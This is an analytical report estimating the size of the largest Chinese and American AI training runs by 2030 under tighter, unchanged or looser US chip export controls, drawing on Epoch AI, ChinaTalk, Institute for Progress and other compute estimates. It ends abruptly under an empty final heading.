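# The largest Chinese AI training runs by 2030 under tighter, unchanged and looser chip export controls

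## How training runs are measured and what computing power China has now

An AI model learns through a training run, a long computation in which thousands of chips process text, images or code and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Models generally improve as developers put more computation into these runs, so the size of the largest run is a common measure of how advanced a developer's or a country's AI can be. Chinese developers have relied mostly on chips from the American company Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which of them China may buy. The size of run that a Chinese developer could manage by 2030 therefore depends partly on American policy, as well as on China's chip factories, money, and how many computers Chinese companies can rent abroad.

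In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and other leading chips, using thresholds for arithmetic speed and for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed, and the department restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but plentiful memory bandwidth. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. In December 2024 the US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip's processor. Separate rules cover the machines that make advanced chips.

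The estimates for 2030 cover three versions of American policy. In the tightened case, the United States allows no legal chip sales, tightly limits Chinese use of computers abroad, enforces its rules more strictly, and widens its controls on chipmaking tools and memory. In the unchanged case, the rules and the actual flow of chips stay through 2030 as they were in early December 2026. In the loosened case, both governments let China buy large yearly volumes of chips one or two generations behind the best, and Chinese developers have open access to computers abroad.

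### From chips to FLOP

The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The total for a run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of running

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of 100,000 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. At 35% utilisation, the cluster delivers about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

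Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs, because chips idle while they wait for data from memory or from one another. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites benchmarks in which H100s reach only 700 to 750 trillion operations a second even on plain matrix multiplication, the work that suits them best. They achieve less in a full training run. Raising utilisation from 35% to 50% would increase the example to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the same number of chips.

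When a developer doesn't disclose its hardware, analysts can estimate training compute from the model instead. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, with two used to compute the model's prediction and four to compute the corrections. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their huge number of parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters are counted. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, applies this rule and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. Such estimates are therefore too low for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

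*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose, sets a fuller standard that covers the compute used in all stages of the final model. Even that total excludes side experiments, which are substantial. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the run that produces the released model accounts for less than half of what developers spend on research computing. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI and provides much of the public data on this subject.) A country therefore needs much more computing power than its largest run uses.

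### A common unit for different chips

Chinese companies use a mixture of Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascend series and a dozen smaller domestic brands. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both use the speed on 8-bit numbers, which on most of these chips is about twice the 16-bit speed. When no 8-bit figure is available, they have to guess. Huawei has not published one for its Ascend 910C, so You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, double the 16-bit rating. On ChinaTalk's numbers, one 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e.

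That figure probably overstates the chip's performance. Tests by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, found that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, and Blablová and Rahman describe Huawei's software as prone to bugs and crashes. H100e understates the H20, which counts as only 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference (running a finished model for users), because inference depends more on memory than on arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI released an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip links as well as raw speed, according to its *AI chips*. H100e is still a usable measure for training, as long as one remembers that Huawei chips do less work per H100e than Nvidia chips.

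Some American policy writing uses B300-equivalents instead, named after a chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Their value in H100e depends on how processing power is measured. The export rules multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. By that measure a B300 is worth about 3.8 H100e, mainly because it is very fast on 4-bit numbers. Blablová and Rahman list the B300 at 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes it worth 2.5 H100s. A forecast of a million B300-equivalents can thus mean 3.8 million H100e by the export rules' measure but 2.5 million for a run in 16-bit arithmetic. Conversions for Huawei's chips have the same problem. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* equates one Blackwell chip with about three 910Cs in what it calls full precision, but with 4.5 to 5.1 chips of the newer 950 series.

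### Yearly additions, holdings and single runs

Published comparisons of AI computing power in China and the United States often look contradictory because they compare different quantities. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares one year's output when it estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It compares two sites when it rates Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A third kind of comparison counts all the chips that each country has accumulated. A country that bought many chips in earlier years can be far behind in yearly production but less far behind in chips held.

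Neither figure determines the size of a run, since a developer can train only on the chips it can gather for months in one place or a few connected places. Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Blablová and Rahman calculate that those chips could in theory perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, almost forty times the worked example above. But dozens of developers share them, inference takes up a substantial part of their computing power, and the largest runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips.

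Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. The difference between owning and using chips matters a great deal for Chinese companies, which rent many chips outside the mainland.

### China's present stock

ChinaTalk's count puts the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It adds up four sources:

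| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases are fairly solid because they rest on company filings and sales data. The estimate for chips abroad, the largest item, is the least certain. ChinaTalk ran a simulation over known projects, chiefly in Southeast Asia, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered access. A companion article instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. ChinaTalk finds the match somewhat reassuring but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.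 That caution seems right, because two rough methods can agree by luck.

Chinese official figures are a partial check. A government speech cited by a ChinaTalk reader put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second) at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, they equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to. The comparison depends entirely on that 16-bit assumption. Particle News' *China claims 1882 exaflops of AI compute far above public tallies* reports a higher official total, which would convert to 1.9 million.

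This was the position at about the end of 2025. The count leaves out H200 orders then awaiting approval and does not subtract chips that have burned out. New chips have arrived since, so the present stock is very likely larger than 2.8 million, but there is no comparable count yet to show how much larger.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI's customs-based explorer, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, found that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 had ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total for China is about an eighth, or a little more, of a world stock of roughly 20 million H100e.

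These shares differ mostly because they count different chips. The 5% covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, and leaves out smuggled chips, smaller Chinese brands and anything rented abroad. ChinaTalk's figures for the same chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of 20 million. Adding the smaller brands and the smuggled chips brings the total to 1.8 million, or 9%. Epoch AI's 10% is based on customs and production records of where chips went, so it can include hardware that the ownership figure misses. It also extends later into 2026. Adding the chips abroad raises the share to 14%. This arithmetic is a reconstruction from ChinaTalk's components, but it leaves little disagreement between the two organisations. The widest share is arguably the most relevant to a training run, since a developer can train on a rented cluster in Malaysia as well as on its own in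 Inner Mongolia.

ChinaTalk itself doubts this last point, arguing that delays over long distances probably rule out the chips abroad for large-scale training. But as one of its readers pointed out, the delay between China and a foreign data centre should not matter, because the chips in a training run need fast links to each other and hardly any to the engineers who started it. Chinese practitioners already seem to train models this way. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, concluded that frontier training in China still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through partners abroad. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* gives as its best guess that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models.

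### The largest Chinese run so far

The best-documented large Chinese run produced Doubao-pro, a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI estimates from the model's parameter count and dataset size that the run used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and rates the estimate as high-precision. By the formula above, about 9,300 H100s could do that in 90 days at 35% utilisation. That is about a third of one percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock, so the country's total supply of chips did not determine the size of this run.

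Doubao-pro is roughly two years old, and the obvious candidate to have overtaken it is Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, for which other models are a guide. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 15.5 trillion tokens for the earlier Kimi K2 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. With those token counts, training K3 would have taken 1.0 × 10²⁵ or 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot AI instead increased its data from K2 in proportion to the active parameters, the usual recipe for getting the most from a given amount of compute, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

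None of these sums includes reinforcement learning, which K3 used heavily. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine teacher models and 51.2 million simulated work environments across training and evaluation. So K3 may well have used as much training compute as Doubao-pro, or more, but probably not many times more.

Weaker evidence suggests larger runs. In August 2026 Reuters relayed a Financial Times report, which it could not verify, that ByteDance was training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters. If the model activates the same fraction of its parameters as K3 and is trained on between 15.5 and 36 trillion tokens, its main training would take 3 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to Feedbagel's *China trains trillion-parameter AI model on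 domestic chips, challenging Nvidia's training monopoly*. Fifty thousand Ascend 910Cs could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. Meituan's chips may have been slower and its run shorter, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the top ten Chinese models had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, against 4.8 times for models from elsewhere. Two more years of growth at the Chinese rate, starting from Doubao-pro, would give a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Judging by parameter counts and training data, no public Chinese model comes near that, which suggests that growth has slowed or that the biggest runs are private.

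A central estimate for the largest Chinese training run completed by December 2026 is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That run used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount used for Doubao-pro, and an undisclosed run could plausibly have used up to about 2 × 10²⁶. ByteDance is the developer most likely to have done such a run, and it publishes much less about its training than Moonshot AI does.

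## How large American training runs may be by 2030

The largest American run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the largest Chinese run completed by December 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. If that pace lasted until 2030, even a very large Chinese run would be small next to the largest American one, but there are good reasons to expect slower growth.

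### Epoch AI's two projections

The better-known figure for 2030, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, dates from August 2024. It appeared in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examines whether it is physically possible for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year. That total is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, the model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in 2023. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow:

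| Constraint | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with linked data centres across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Production of AI chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as data moves through ever larger models | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to bind. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also projected 30 gigawatts for all American AI data centres in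 2030. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

The second projection is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025. It extends the trend in training compute, which has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and finds no decisive obstacle to that growth continuing. On that basis, the largest run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, on a cluster that cost around $200 billion and drew about 10 gigawatts. The $200 billion is the price of the hardware, which the developer would keep using for other work, so one model's share of the cost would be billions of dollars.

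The 1,000-fold increase gives a total of 10²⁹ FLOP only if the largest run of 2025 used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP from Grok 4's level would take a 200-fold increase, or growth of less than threefold a year to the end of 2030.

The two projections also differ on how long a run lasts. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, so the 2024 calculation implies a run of about seven months. By 2025 Epoch AI thought run lengths might stop growing, since reports suggested leading developers had settled at around two months. A two-month run would need about 20 gigawatts to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and about 10 gigawatts, the same as in the 2025 projection, to reach 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2024 figure is higher mainly because it assumes a much longer run.

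Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of five times a year and states that the underlying trends "appear set to continue through 2030". It gives no new total for 2030. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030, eight times the higher of the two projections.

### The chips that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need

A 90-day run at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would need about 74 million H100e to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is nearly four times all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and about fifty times the 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2, the largest known data centre.

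Running for 180 days halves the requirement to 37 million. Also raising utilisation to 50% reduces it to 26 million, and then using 8-bit arithmetic reduces it to 13 million. The switch to 8-bit is the most likely of these changes, and some developers have probably made it already. A 180-day run is harder to justify, because a competitor who starts later can use better algorithms and newer chips and still finish at about the same time.

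No single site is close to supporting a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP yet. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, Hyperion could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 2 × 10²⁸ in 8-bit. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) earlier forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Developers can go further by linking sites, as Google did to train Gemini Ultra, but a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take the equivalent of ten Hyperions even in 8-bit arithmetic.

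### Why runs may fall short of the trend

Developers have already chosen to do smaller training runs than they could have. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for its main training. But it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. If reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model gives better returns than training a bigger model, the largest run can stop growing for a while even as total spending rises sharply.

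Growth has probably resumed since, but outsiders can't measure it well. Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and the figures that circulate for 2026 come from forum posts. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an estimate of what Anthropic could have done, assuming it used about 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% utilisation. If it is right, the largest training run only doubled in size in the nine months or so after Grok 4, when the trend implied it would more than triple.

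The more basic problem is that runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute. The compute in new chips is growing 2.5 times a year, and the compute used in the largest runs is growing five times a year. If the installed stock grows at the same rate as new chips, a run's share of it doubles every year, to 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030. No developer will have 80% of the world's chips free for one run. Longer runs and 8-bit arithmetic would postpone this limit. But longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

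The leading developers have room to take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry. If the two started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

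Electricity supply may slow the industry before 2030. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5 times a year, it would rise from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 1.2 billion by mid-2030. With the efficiency gains that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, each H100e would draw about 425 watts in 2030, including cooling and other equipment. The stock would need over 500 gigawatts, more than the 477 gigawatts that American power stations produced on average in 2023. Efficiency may improve faster than Epoch AI assumed, but it would have to improve much faster to sustain that growth. If the stock doubled every year instead, it would reach about 450 million H100e and draw around 190 gigawatts, which is still a huge amount but more plausible.

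The power outlook for a single developer has improved since 2024. OpenAI forecast internally that its capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI allowed for all American AI data centres combined in 2030 now looks too low. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Chip factories are under strain, however. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers were still asking for more.

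Training runs compete with paying users for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing 3.4 times a year while demand is growing about tenfold. When chips are this scarce, each one that a developer assigns to training costs it revenue. But Epoch AI also argues that training and inference partly substitute for each other. Using ten times the training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model of the same quality roughly tenfold, so a developer that used 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training could do as well with 10 of each. This gives developers a good reason to keep training budgets large over several years, but it is less help to a developer that is short of chips this quarter.

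Training data is a less certain limit. Epoch AI thinks developers may use up the public stock of human-written text before 2027 but can turn to images, video and AI-generated text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another unofficial analysis on LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It projects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and estimates that the model will need 4.5 times as much data as is available. Such a shortage makes a larger run less useful, so developers are less willing to pay for one.

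Regulation, a loss of investor confidence or an agreed slowdown could also break the trend. Short pauses would have modest effects. If runs are growing threefold a year, a six-month delay would make the largest run at any later date about 1.7 times smaller, and a two-year halt would make it nine times smaller.

### Low, central and high figures

The figures below are for the largest run an American developer completes by the end of 2030. The chip counts assume 90 days at 35% utilisation, and the power column assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 425 watts per H100e.

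| | Total FLOP | H100e, 16-bit | H100e, 8-bit | Power | Yearly growth since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 million | 4 million | 1.6 GW | 2.0× |
| Central | 1 × 10²⁹ | 37 million | 19 million | 8 GW | 2.6× |
| High | 5 × 10²⁹ | 190 million | 93 million | 40 GW | 3.5× |

The central figure matches Epoch AI's 2025 projection but assumes slower growth from a higher starting point. It assumes the largest run will grow about as fast as chip supply is growing now, which is half the historical pace. A run of this size looks attainable, because Hyperion alone could perform a fifth of it in early 2028, and in 8-bit arithmetic it would take about 4% of a world stock of 450 million H100e. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a similar unofficial estimate, that training compute will grow 2,000 to 10,000 times between 2022 and 2030, which from GPT-4's level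 means 4 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP remains feasible, but developers would have to train for longer or concentrate more chips than the central case assumes.

The low figure is what Hyperion could do by itself in early 2028, so it applies if the largest run stops growing at about that point. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a similar conservative scenario, in which AI progress disappoints and spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. If $200 billion pays for 10²⁹ FLOP, $30 billion pays for about 1.5 × 10²⁸.

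In the same study's aggressive scenario, investors come to expect widespread automation and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion. Scaling compute in proportion to cost gives a training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would use about a fifth of a stock of 450 million H100e even in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI had already lowered the investment assumptions in its median and aggressive scenarios because the first versions implied unreasonable power demand. Unbroken fivefold growth would lead to a run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is too unlikely to serve as the high figure because it would need about 290 million H100e, nearly two-thirds of that stock.

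## The case that chip controls will keep Chinese training runs far smaller

How close a Chinese developer could come to the American figures for 2030 depends first on how many AI chips China can get. Some analysts think American policy largely determines that number. They grant that China has plenty of engineers, electricity and data, but argue that its factories make so few good AI chips that most large additions to its compute have to come from American-designed chips, whose sale Washington can allow or block. The most detailed versions of this argument date from late 2025, when the Trump administration was deciding which Nvidia chips China could buy.

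### The B30A model

The B30A was a reduced version of Nvidia's B300, planned for the Chinese market. According to press reports, it would have had half the B300's speed and memory bandwidth at about half the price. Developers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so limiting each chip's speed does little if sales are unlimited. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same total speed, mostly because twice as many chips need more networking. Trump decided against selling the chip, but the paper's model is still the clearest account of how sales would change the balance of computing power between the US and China.

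The model counts the compute in new chips that each country acquires during 2026, in B300-equivalents as measured under the export rules. It assumes that chips designed by American companies will total 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 26 million H100e. It assumes that Chinese companies will make 167,000, the average of two forecasts for Huawei (62,000 and 160,000) multiplied by 1.5 to allow for smaller brands. American customers get 75% of the American-designed chips that don't go to China, and customers in partner countries get the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States gains 5.2 million B300-equivalents and China gains 167,000, which gives the headline ratio of 31 to 1.

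The other scenarios differ in how many American chips reach China. For smuggling, the researchers start from an estimate that 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, or about 4% of American output, and apply the same share to 2026. For legal sales, they suppose that China buys either 26% of Nvidia's planned output, its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, or 45%, as in 2024, when Chinese stockpiling supplied well over 40% of some toolmakers' revenue. In the most aggressive scenario, Google, Amazon and the other American designers also sell to China at the 45% rate. Each scenario has one version in which chipmakers produce extra chips to fill Chinese orders and another in which those orders come out of a fixed total.

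| Scenario for 2026 | China's gain (B300-equivalents) | US gain ÷ China's gain, extra production | US gain ÷ China's gain, fixed production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 167,000 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, smuggling at the 2024 rate | 440,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Nvidia sells 26% of planned output | 1.3 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells 45% of planned output | 2.1 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American designers sell 45% | 3.3 million | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead by 1.1 to 1) |

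The ratios are the researchers' own, and the column for China's gain follows from their assumptions. In this model, China gets more computing power from smuggled chips (276,000 B300-equivalents) than from chips it makes (167,000), so the 31 to 1 ratio requires strict enforcement as well as strict rules. The ratio also depends on the forecast for Huawei. Using only the higher of the two forecasts would give about 22 to 1, and using only the lower one would give about 56 to 1.

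In December 2025 the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Trump did approve for sale. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) assumes that Chinese buyers spend the same amount but get only 70% as much compute, and that Beijing adds up to $15 billion in subsidies. Without exports or smuggling, the American advantage is 21 to 1 if developers train in 8-bit arithmetic and 49 to 1 if they can use the faster 4-bit arithmetic of the newest chips, which the H200 lacks. Unrestricted H200 sales reduce the advantage to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. Most of the American lead disappears, though less of it than with B30A sales.

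### McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia

The Institute for Progress takes Chinese output mostly from other people's forecasts. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, tests whether Huawei could catch up even if those forecasts were far too low. He multiplies the chip speeds that Huawei and Nvidia have announced for future years by assumed production. He assumes that Nvidia makes 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and increases output by 50% in each of the next two years. In his main case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. In his high case, it makes twice as many in each year.

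Even in the high case, Huawei produces 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls although Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. McGuire calculates that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as fast as Huawei's best in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as fast by late 2027. Huawei's own plans for 2026 include chips slower than its existing 910C. McGuire says this is because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't move beyond its 7-nanometre process without equipment that the United States and its allies refuse to sell.

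He claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's compute in 2027 even if it increased chip production a hundredfold. He doesn't show the calculation, but the claim follows from his assumptions. If four million of Huawei's newer 950-series chips amount to 2% of Nvidia's output in 2027, then 80 million, a hundred times the high figure for 2025, would amount to about 40%. Nobody expects a hundredfold increase, so his 2% estimate is more useful.

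That share depends partly on how one measures speed. McGuire uses the export rules' measure, which favours Nvidia's newest chips. In 16-bit arithmetic a B300 is worth about 3.2 of Huawei's 910Cs instead of five, which would raise Huawei's share by up to half, but the 910C's weaker performance in practice cancels most of that increase. McGuire also leaves out other companies on both sides, which he thinks makes China look stronger than it is. The smaller brand Cambricon might add 12% to Huawei's total, while Google's chips alone would add 34% to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, under 4%, is close to his high case.

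McGuire estimates that legal sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these sales would equal 3 million H100e, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China at the end of 2025. McGuire's high case for 2027, four million chips that are each slower than a 910C, comes to less than 3.1 million H100e, which is consistent with his claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also considers the number of chips decisive and distinguishes between selling China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling it several million.

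### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, used similar figures to argue for tighter controls. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes. In one, the United States cuts off smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and sales and servicing of chipmaking tools. It also curbs what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has nothing comparable to the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves these routes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind despite China's weak chip production.

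Anthropic gives no training-run sizes for either outcome. If the largest runs grow threefold a year, a Chinese developer 12 to 24 months behind would have runs roughly three to nine times smaller than the largest American ones, far below a gap of 31 to 1. The estimate is rough because developers can also narrow a capability gap with better algorithms or distillation.

The paper's compute figures are not independent evidence. Its claim that Huawei will make 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027 matches McGuire's high case. It also cites a study for an American advantage of roughly 11 to 1 if the United States strengthens its restrictions. That figure appears to come from the Institute for Progress scenario of a ban with smuggling, but the institute gets 11 to 1 with weak enforcement and 31 to 1 with strict enforcement.

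Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones and needs large numbers of the same scarce chips. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* for assuming that transformative AI will arrive within two years and spread through armies and economies almost at once, and for considering only two futures. He adds that many of the people best able to criticise the paper work for Anthropic or hope to. Most of his objections concern how soon AI will change the balance of power, so they do little to weaken the paper's comparison of chip supplies.

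The Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips on 16 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). This was one of the steps that Anthropic wanted.

### From national ratios to a single run

These ratios all compare what whole countries acquire in a year. Neither the Institute for Progress nor McGuire estimates the size of a training run, which is harder to infer from the ratios than it seems.

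China's existing chips soften the effect of one year of strict controls, though several such years in a row would matter much more. The United States holds about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, or roughly 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.8 million, which makes the ratio about 5 to 1. If 2026 followed the strictest B30A scenario, the United States would add nearly 20 million H100e and China about 630,000, and the ratio would double to 10 to 1. If Nvidia instead sold China 26% of its planned output, the ratio would end the year at about 4.5 to 1.

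Chinese runs have also been smaller than national chip totals alone would predict. The largest American run with a published estimate is ten times the central estimate for the largest Chinese one, although the American chip stock is only about five times as large. Even the 630,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips in the strictest scenario could, in theory, perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, more than thirty times the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far. No developer would get all of those chips, but strict controls still leave room for Chinese runs to grow a good deal.

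McGuire connects national totals to a single site. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided three million H200s equally, each would have 750,000. He thinks each company would use its chips mainly for training and could put them all in one data centre, since training is easiest that way. That data centre would have been about three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025. It could perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, about forty times the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far. But Colossus 2 already has twice as many H100e as that site would, and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is only 2% of the central American figure for 2030. One large sale would therefore help China for a few years at most, and the effect on 2030 depends on whether sales continue.

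Total compute still matters because developers need so much of it for experiments. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A Chinese developer might match an American training run by devoting nearly all of its chips to one run, but it would then have few left for experiments to decide what to train.

### Would China buy, and would others go without?

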